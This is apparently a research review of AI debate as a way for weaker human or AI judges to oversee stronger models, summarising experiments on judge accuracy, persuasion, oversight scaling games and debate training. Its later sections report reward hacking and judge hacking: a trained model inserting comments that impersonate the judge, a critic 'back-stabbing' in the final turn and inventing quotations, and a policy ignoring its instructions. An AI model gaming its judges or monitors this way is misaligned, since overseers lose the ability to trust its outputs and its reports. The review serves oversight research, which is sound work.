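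The main weakness of this design is that readers of the debates can record only what they notice. If the debaters learn to make obfuscated arguments, readers may miss them, and an evaluator who failed to predict them will seem more accurate than they were. Using questions with known answers would help, because readers could start with the debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer. The design also requires repeated training, which is more practical with small models, but evaluators who can predict how small models behave may not be able to predict stronger ones.

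Nobody appears to have published an experiment like this with human forecasters and an oversight protocol, but several recent studies show that the outcomes can be measured. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts how often models in eight environments score well by doing something the task's designers didn't intend. Training models to reason raised the rate by 32% to 170% in four pairs of open models. An evaluator could have tried to predict that increase in advance. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) addresses the related problem of predicting misalignment from training data.

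*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) is the closest work on training, but its forecasts come from a simulator rather than people. The paper studies reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a loophole without doing the task. The simulator learns from ten training runs of a small model on coding problems, then predicts when hacking will first appear in at least half of a larger model's attempts. Its typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five real runs of the larger model.

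Deng and colleagues found that forecasters can't reliably predict which model will be the first to hack most of the time by picking one that already hacks often. Some models that rarely hacked at first soon did so constantly, and the order of the training problems made a large difference. Repeated runs with identical settings also varied, so a forecast should be a range of probabilities rather than a single date. The simulator covers only two loopholes that the researchers already knew about, and it can't identify new ones.

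## Experiments with human judges of AI debates

Most experiments on debate measure how often human judges pick the right side on questions whose answers the researchers already know. A judge can do this without predicting any of the arguments, so the results are poor evidence about how well people foresee an AI system's strategy. They are better evidence about how much harm it does when people don't foresee it, at least with the debaters researchers have tried so far.

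### Debates about a hidden text

The first results were discouraging. Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that neither one-turn nor two-turn debates helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions.

Later researchers got better results with longer debates about a text that only the debaters could read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. Each question concerned a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters and had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Each debater defended one answer and could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, and the software marked the quotes as genuine.

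After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability on the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continued twice and finished 80% sure scored −0.42 if they were right and −2.42 if they were wrong. Long debates therefore cost a little and confident mistakes cost a lot. In the consultancy condition, a single debater defended an answer that had a 50% chance of being right, with twice as much space per turn.

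| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, debate beat consultancy by ten points, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). The debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. The scores are less impressive, since only the judges of human debates averaged better than −1, the score a judge would have received for saying 50% at the start and stopping.

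With GPT-4, adding a second debater made no measurable difference to judges' accuracy. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. Consultancy may therefore look safe when researchers test it with a model that defends wrong answers poorly, but fail with a model that defends them well.

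*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) also hid a text from the judge, but used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without help. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive.

In these experiments, genuine quotations gave judges the kind of checkable facts that Irving and colleagues had insisted on. But an AI system that knows more science than its judge won't always have a short passage to quote that answers the question.

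### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Michael and colleagues reviewed the human sessions that ended in a wrong verdict, about two dozen debates and as many consultancies, and recorded the causes. Many sessions had more than one cause.

In consultancy, the most common problem was that the judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant (52% of mistakes). The judge had to guess what the consultant was leaving out and ask for it. In debate, a second debater who has read the story can quote the missing passage.

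In the debates that judges got wrong, the most common problem was that the honest debater failed to use important evidence (46%). The judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of these debates, and the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge held in 29%.

In a third of the mistaken debates, the judge stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after changing their mind. This is the closest the experiment comes to showing a failure of foresight, because the judge had heard a convincing argument and didn't allow for a reply in the next round. Designers can fix this by requiring one more round after the first and after any change of mind, which doesn't depend on judges having better foresight.

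Michael and colleagues expect debate to improve as debaters become more skilled, since honest debaters will overlook less evidence. They expect consultancy to get worse, because consultants will get better at hiding things. The second prediction seems safer, because dishonest debaters will also become more skilled and may use some of that skill to find the judge's false intuitions. The experiment also had only 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, and the researchers added consultancy late in the project.

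### Judges with strong prior beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already have opinions. The judges were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, chosen from 650 candidates. They assessed claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources. Each session lasted three rounds, and judges could ask questions.

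| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate's overall advantage of about ten points is statistically significant, but its advantage among sceptics alone is not (p = 0.2). Both groups began with similar accuracy, so sensible general views about the pandemic did little to help people judge particular claims.

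Mainstream judges were easy to mislead in consultancy. When they began with the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% still had the right answer at the end, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of all debate sessions and 22.9% of all consultancy sessions.

Consultancy also left judges with badly calibrated confidence. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. Judges would have scored 0.25 by always saying 50%, which is better than they did after consultancy.

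### Balancing what judges believe beforehand

High accuracy after a debate may only mean that the judges already knew the answer. If 80% of judges are right beforehand and the debate changes nobody's mind, accuracy will still be 80%, and the debate may appear to have worked. There will also be few mistaken judges for the debate to correct.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) balanced judges' prior beliefs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten technologies and discoveries that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and images of black holes. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build reliable ones. The researchers aimed for about half of the judges in each condition to start with the right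 general belief, and removed people at random from the larger group where necessary. They could then measure how often debate corrected a mistaken judge and how often it misled a correct one.

The participant next chose between two specific statements and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair, the choice was whether the United States in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights or paid for research and concluded that they weren't viable. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will tend to choose the second. The participant then read a debate and answered again.

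Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each wrote three statements of up to 100 words, without seeing the other's statement from the same round. In the supersonic debate, one side pointed to the Concorde, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Consultancy used the same model for the same number of rounds, but the judge could ask it questions. The study kept responses from 507 people, each of whom saw only one debate or consultancy.

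| Condition | Judges or groups | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 judges | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 92 judges | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 89 judges | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Majority vote | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Discussion among people | 127 judges | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
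| Discussion with two AI models | 105 judges | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% in debate is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). Nineteen judges went from wrong to right, and only four went from right to wrong. Consultants changed more judges' minds than debaters did, but 16 judges went from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong.

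The debate judges' final accuracy of 57.6% was not high, and coin flips would give at least 53 right answers out of 92 about 9% of the time. The debate group also started below chance, which left it more room to improve than the consultancy group, and the balancing had worked less well for consultancy (48 judges with the right general belief and 32 with the wrong one). A simple test comparing only the final accuracies, 53 of 92 for debate and 39 of 80 for consultancy, gives a p-value of about 0.25. The evidence that debate helped therefore comes mostly from the direction of the changes in accuracy, and Carro and colleagues report no test directly comparing debate with consultancy for human judges.

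Most of the gain came from judges who started with the wrong general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, while the other judges' accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is significant on its own. In another condition, judges read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, which is close to the result for ordinary debate, so what they learned may have carried over. However, this accuracy isn't significantly above chance.

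The judges in this experiment were much less accurate than those in the hidden-text experiments. One plausible reason is that they had no verified quotations and were not allowed to look anything up. When one debater says that the Concorde flew passengers and the other denies it, a judge who has never heard of the Concorde can only judge which claim sounds more likely.

### Confidence, voting and discussion

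Even unreliable judges can be useful if they know when they are likely to be right. Carro and colleagues tested this by measuring selective accuracy, the accuracy of only those verdicts given with confidence at or above a threshold. They pooled the post-debate answers of judges from the debate and discussion conditions. Without a threshold, 61.3% of the verdicts were right. Accuracy rose to 74.0% at a threshold of 75 and 75.0% at 85, but only 27.6% of the verdicts reached the threshold of 85. A developer could accept those and send the rest to someone with more time or expertise.

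Judges' confidence is informative only under some protocols. After consultancy, average confidence rose from 57.4 to 73.4, although accuracy didn't improve. After debate, confidence rose less, from 58.2 to 67.9. Debate judges can be overconfident too. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

Voting gave the highest accuracy. Using existing data, Carro and colleagues formed groups of three from judges who had read debates on the same claim, and calculated how each group would have voted. In a confidence-weighted vote, one judge with a confidence of 90 can outvote two with 40 and 45. This method was 65.3% accurate, compared with 62.5% for a simple majority, but the difference is only two groups out of 72.

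Three independent judges who are each right with probability p will reach a correct majority with probability

3p² − 2p³.

If p is 0.59, roughly the accuracy of all the judges who read a debate on the claim they were judging, this gives about 63%. The simple majority did almost exactly as well as this predicts, so voting seems to help by cancelling out independent mistakes. Condorcet's theorem also implies voting would lower accuracy on claims where most judges are wrong, and a dishonest debater would try to find those claims.

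Discussion did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. Groups of two to four people read the debate, then talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. Judges who discussed the debate with two AI models, one arguing for each statement, improved slightly, but the change could easily be due to chance. It is therefore better to collect votes before the judges talk, at least if their confidence will count.

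### AI systems that persuade better than experts

A much larger set of experiments suggests a less favorable view of human judges. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers measured how much further opinions moved than after a non-political chat.

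AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points. The human persuaders did worse:

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

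The elite debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them talk to the AI system, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After this coaching they were slightly more persuasive, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant, and the AI systems still led by 4.1 points.

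The AI systems' lead disappeared when the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, at about 55 words every 92 seconds instead of nearly 300 words almost instantly. This also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all kinds of persuader, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of claims that were false barely correlated with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). This is fairly direct evidence that people are bad at recognising false claims while being persuaded.

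In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence. In a follow-up survey in September 2026, the AI systems' effect on policy opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was undetectable.

These findings are consistent with the debate experiments. The participants heard from one persuader, without the opponent who, in a debate, is mainly responsible for spotting false claims. That makes the setting similar to consultancy, and debate judges also accepted wrong answers from lone consultants. Policy opinions can't be checked against correct answers, so the experiments couldn't measure whether persuasion made anyone more accurate.

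If people respond more to the number of claims than to their accuracy, a dishonest debater can pack a short statement with false claims that each take longer to refute than to make. The 100-word limit in the supersonic debate applied equally to both sides, so neither could win by length, but either could still use this strategy. To prevent this, a designer would have to make the debaters settle one claim at a time, as in the dispute about 1,024 numbers.

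### Separating discernment from leaning

Accuracy can hide the difference between a judge who can't tell truth from falsehood and one who can but leans to one side. Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose that a consultant is right half the time. Count siding with a correct consultant as a hit and siding with a mistaken one as a false alarm. Discernment is again d′, and the judge's leaning is

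c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

A judge with c = 0 leans neither way, and a judge with a negative c leans towards believing the consultant. A judge with 70% hits and 30% false alarms is right 70% of the time, with a d′ of 1.05 and c = 0. A judge with 95% hits and 55% false alarms is also right 70% of the time, but has a d′ of 1.52 and leans strongly towards belief (c = −0.89). The second judge could be right more often by becoming more suspicious.

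Rahman and colleagues don't report these measures for their consultancy sessions, but their results are detailed enough to calculate them. The first row below uses the answers judges gave before hearing the consultant.

| Judges' answers | Sided with a correct consultant | Sided with a mistaken consultant | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before consultancy | 62% | 39% | 0.58 | −0.01 |
| After consultancy | 84% | 63% | 0.67 | −0.66 |

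The consultants barely changed how well the judges told true claims from false ones. They mostly pulled the judges towards whatever they were arguing. The small fall in accuracy, from 61.4% to 60.0%, conceals this completely. Removing the leaning wouldn't help very much, though, because a judge with a d′ of 0.67 and no leaning is right only about 63% of the time. (The calculation treats the sessions as independent, although the same people judged several each.)

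The judges who questioned GPT-4 about science-fiction stories leaned slightly towards disbelief instead. They sided with it 74% of the time when it was right and 13% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of 1.77.

In a debate, a judge might lean towards the first speaker, the longer argument, or the side they already agreed with. Researchers could measure each bias separately by recording which side had that advantage and which side was right. Scoring judges on every subclaim in a debate is more ambitious and is still a proposal without data. It would need reliable labels for which subclaims are manipulative, and these are hard to produce because a claim can be true on its own but misleading in context.

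### Debaters who had not trained against their judges

The main limitation of all these experiments is that nobody trained the debaters to beat these particular judges. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 followed written instructions to argue for the sides researchers assigned them. Neither model had thousands of debates before the same judges in which to learn their recurring mistakes and adjust. The human debaters got results after every debate, but Michael and colleagues acknowledge that these debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies.

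The experiments estimate how often judges are wrong about claims that the debaters did not choose. This average-case error can be low even if a trained debater could win every time. Confidence thresholds have the same weakness, because training a debater on confidence-weighted verdicts rewards it for finding mistakes that judges make confidently.

Carro and colleagues also ruled out one of the most effective dishonest strategies, switching between meanings of an ambiguous statement. They worried that a model tuned to be truthful would use ambiguous wording to avoid arguing its assigned position, so they required each debater to argue consistently from the general belief behind its statement. In the supersonic debate, for example, the dishonest side had to maintain that no reliable supersonic aircraft had ever existed. A system trained only to win could switch between meanings, as dishonest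 players did in the early human trials.

Testing this properly would mean training debaters on human verdicts and then measuring how accurate the same people remain. The cost of human judging is a serious obstacle, since the COVID-19 sessions took about 11 minutes each and 10,000 training debates at that rate would need more than 1,800 hours. AI judges are much cheaper. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by AI judges.

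## Experiments with weaker AI judges in place of people

AI judges are cheap enough for researchers to train debaters on tens of thousands of verdicts. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) used 512 debates per training step, and they estimate that a 100-step run costs around $250.

Researchers usually pick a judge that is weaker than the debaters, to imitate people supervising systems more capable than themselves. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes such models as stand-ins for human judges. Using them this way assumes that a person judging a very capable AI system would make roughly the same kinds of errors as a small model judging a larger one. That assumption may not hold, because two models with similar training could follow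 each other's explanations unusually well or overlook the same mistakes.

Other researchers think developers will use AI judges in practice, so they don't see these judges as stand-ins for people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post that accompanies a 2026 paper of the same name, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current AI systems to supply the reward for training the next generation. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules. They would hand the judge's job to AI but keep the designer's and certifier's jobs, which depend much more on prediction.

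### Measuring the capability gap

The capability gap is the difference in ability between the overseen system and its judge. Elo ratings, which come from chess, are one way to measure it. They turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning. If the overseer has rating G and the system it oversees has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal players each win half the time. A player 200 points behind wins about 24% of the time, and a player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

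In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent it. They took each model's general Elo from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, and used each game's results to calculate two more ratings for the model, one as overseer and one as opponent.

In their model, game-specific Elo stays flat until a system is capable enough to play at all, then rises linearly with general Elo, and levels off once the system has mastered the game. They checked this on a simple game in which two players take turns to count up by one to four numbers, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A system that has learned to always stop at 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't improve any further. If the slope of the rising part is 0.5 for both roles, a 400-point gap in general Elo becomes a 200-point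 gap in the game, and the weaker player's chance of winning rises from 9% to 24%.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after two debaters have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

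These rates are for a form of recursive oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The process works only if every step succeeds. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best chance of success, but extra steps don't necessarily help much. Suppose each general point is worth one point in the game, and overseers have a built-in advantage of 200 points over an equally able opponent. An overseer facing a system 400 points above it is effectively 200 points behind and succeeds 24% of the time. Adding a model halfway between them makes both contests even, so the chance that both steps succeed is 25%. With three steps, each succeeds 59% of the time, but all three succeed only 21% of the time.

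Debate's lead is smaller than it looks, because a judge choosing between two sides is right half the time by guessing, while someone guessing in the other games may have much worse odds. Debate's success rate of 51.7% is also far too low for safety, and Engels and colleagues find that all four games' rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger. More encouragingly, judges improved with general ability on three of the four sets of debate questions, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. More capable attackers did do better in the backdoor game, but only because more of their malicious code worked, not because their working backdoors were harder to spot.

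The games provide little evidence about trained opponents. The models followed written instructions, and the debate game's design relied on the assumption that debaters would oppose each other instead of cooperating to deceive the judge.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elo represents the judge's weakness as a single number, but debate can help one weak judge and not another. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate beat direct question answering when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but the results on other tasks were mixed. When the AI systems could choose which answer to defend, judges accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

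In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate works. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued that it was correct. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which could agree or disagree, while consultancy had no critic. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct.

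The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions with how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 80% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44 because it never identifies an incorrect solution. The table shows how many points debate added to this score over consultancy. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the solution for itself.

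| Strong model and judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate | Checking in consultancy | Checking in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

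(With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points.)

Debate helped only where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two lowest-ranked pairs, the critic was barely better. The judges in those pairs also checked solutions less often when a critic was present, and tended to summarise its objection as if it were a witness's testimony. The researchers can't tell which problem mattered more, because both occurred in the same two pairs and five pairs is a small sample.

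Judges that were better at solving the problems did not necessarily gain more from debate. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one in eight but gained a lot, while gpt-oss-20B solved more than half and gained almost nothing. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same research, says that debate helps once the judge passes a capability threshold. Irving and Askell suspected in 2019 that such a threshold existed for people. If it does, it probably depends more on the ability to check an objection than on the ability to find an answer.

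Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges who saw further rebuttals reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. This differs from the long debates in theory, where each reply narrows the dispute. The tasks may explain the difference, since one failing test case is enough to show that a program is wrong.

All five pairs came from one company's family of models. A reader of the post pointed out that a critic might therefore miss the same errors as its judge, and the authors thought this was likely. Human judges wouldn't share a model's blind spots to the same extent, but they might also find its explanations harder to follow.

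### AI judges on the same debates as people

Carro and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because they showed debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to both people and AI models. People became more accurate after debate. The AI judges' results were mixed:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
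| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline are statistically significant. The larger models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so debate could raise their accuracy less than people's, which started at about 41%.

The researchers tried to make the comparison fairer by instructing AI judges to hold a true or false general belief about each topic. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief was right 13.1% of the time before the debates and 8.1% afterwards. GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Accuracy more than doubled among people who actually held a false belief. A model may treat an assigned belief as a role it has to keep playing, which would make it a poor substitute for a person who is mistaken.

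Voting also helped people more than it helped copies of a model. A majority of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 was right 50.5% of the time before debate and 53.8% after, a difference that could easily be chance, and seven copies did no better. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so voting cancels out few of them. When the copies discussed the debate, those in a correct minority gave up their view more often (25.8%) than those in a mistaken minority (17.7%). Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

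### Training against a fixed judge

A model that follows written instructions uses the strategies it readily produces. Training reinforces strategies that win, which may include some that nobody had listed. Judge hacking means winning verdicts by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), an early training experiment, found that judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with less trained ones. Training consultants the same way didn't improve judges' accuracy. However, judges did about as well with two consultants who never saw each other's arguments, so the trained debaters may not have been refuting each other much.

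Researchers can preview some effects of training by generating many answers and keeping the ones the judge rates highest. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and weaker judges. On programming problems, the judge accepted more of the solutions selected this way, but fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic fixed this, and selecting the strongest critiques as well made no detectable difference. The method can find loopholes without training the model, but only those the model already uses fairly often. A trick that appears in one answer out of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of turning up among ten, whereas training can gradually make it common.

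In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition maths problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The model being trained, called the policy, was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout training. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below this level and soon passed it.

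In the baseline condition, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. In debate, the same policy also plays Bob, a critic who reads the solution and replies before the judge decides. The judge gives eight separate verdicts on each solution. If six favour Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The researchers did not use the true answers to set these rewards, but did use them to measure what was happening. They also trained one policy directly on the true answers, to see roughly how well any judge-based method could do.

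They measured hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which shows how closely the judge's verdicts track the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Here TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of incorrect solutions it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose that 700 out of 1,000 solutions are correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 630 of the correct ones and 90 of the incorrect ones, so its MCC is 0.61. Later, it accepts 690 of the correct ones and 270 of the incorrect ones. Its MCC has fallen to 0.20, and Alice's success rate has risen from 72% to 96% even though no more of her solutions are correct.

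The baseline roughly followed this pattern. Alice's reward kept rising while the MCC fell, and her accuracy peaked and then declined. With debate, the MCC stayed steady for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the true answers.

The 2-point difference in peak accuracy is small and comes from four debate runs and three baseline runs. The researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate certainty because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The stability after the peak matters more because, on a task without known answers, developers couldn't see when accuracy started to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

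### Strategies that training found

In the baseline, Alice learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or Bob into her solutions. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. She also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A designer might have predicted that Alice would sound confident, but faking verdicts is a less obvious strategy.

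The researchers' other attempts to prevent hacking show how unreliable a designer's intuition can be. They showed the judge two solutions side by side, expecting a correct one to expose the faults in a wrong one, but Alice hacked this judge faster. They also asked her to write short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time, but her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. A designer who relied on reasoning alone might have adopted either idea.

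Instructions were also a poor guide to the final behaviour. In most runs, the researchers told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. He often conceded at first but rarely did late in training, because his reward depended on Alice losing. He ended up behaving the same way when given more adversarial instructions. In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. She started ignoring the instruction after about 20% of a baseline run, and her accuracy then reached a similar peak to that of a policy with normal instructions. To predict what debaters will do, a designer therefore has to look more at what the judge rewards than at the debaters' instructions.

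Kenton and colleagues also found that hacking happened faster when they trained on a fifth of the problems. They suggest this is because a judge's errors may be similar on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. Alice could learn one persuasive trick from a few problems and use it on all the others, which would make the worst-case error discussed earlier more serious in practice.

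### Why critics won by length

Debate didn't stop the hacking until the researchers restricted Bob. In preliminary experiments without a length limit, his critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem. The judge found longer arguments more convincing. Bob could also read Alice's solution before choosing his attack, while she had to prepare for every possible attack.

Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If Bob wins every debate, Alice gets no reward whether or not her solution is correct, so training doesn't favour correct solutions.

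In response, the researchers limited Bob's critique to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced his reward in proportion to any excess. They did not limit his private reasoning. All three limits kept training stable, though at 150 words he became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues now think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless designers restrict the players.

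A word limit makes some honest criticism harder. Suppose Alice's proof uses a theorem that doesn't apply because a condition from four steps earlier fails. Bob may need to state the condition, show that it fails and explain why the final answer changes. If he can't do this in 150 words, he may do better with a simpler, less important objection. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that the limit could therefore lead the judge to miss subtle flaws.

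Bob may have trouble convincing the judge of the correct verdict even when he can identify it. In a separate experiment, he learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded him for correct classifications. When they rewarded him for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for him to learn from. This is a problem for the claim that refuting a lie is easier than lying, because a refutation works only if the judge accepts it.

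Even with the limit, many of Bob's critiques were poor. He sometimes found real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he complained about trivial ambiguities too, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When the judge was deliberately weakened by limiting it to fewer than 50 words and removing its private reasoning, he routinely invented quotations. Letting Alice reply improved the verdicts and her accuracy, although her replies included capital letters and accusations of her own.

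Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't think Bob has to be honest. Developers would use only Alice's opening solution after training, so they can treat Bob as a lawyer who makes the strongest case he can. This seems reasonable as long as his tricks don't distort what Alice learns. It would be much less reasonable if developers later used the same model to criticise other systems' work, since training would have taught it to invent flaws.

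### A critic with the last word

In the experiments by Wells and colleagues, the critic exploited the judge more severely. A Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters played both debaters, and the weaker judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer solved a maths problem, the critic responded, the proposer replied and the critic spoke last.

After about 50 steps of training, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then declare the solution incorrect in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply, a strategy the researchers call "back-stab". A second, stronger judge was vulnerable to the same critic, but its accuracy declined more slowly.

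Surprisingly, the proposer's accuracy kept rising. Training compares several attempts at the same problem, so the proposer can learn as long as correct solutions do somewhat better than incorrect ones. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 10% of the correct ones and 2% of the incorrect ones. Its verdicts are right only about 28% of the time, but a correct solution is five times as likely to be accepted as an incorrect one. With the weaker judge, debate produced a more accurate proposer than consultancy. The published plots come from one run per condition, and the researchers put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for consultancy.

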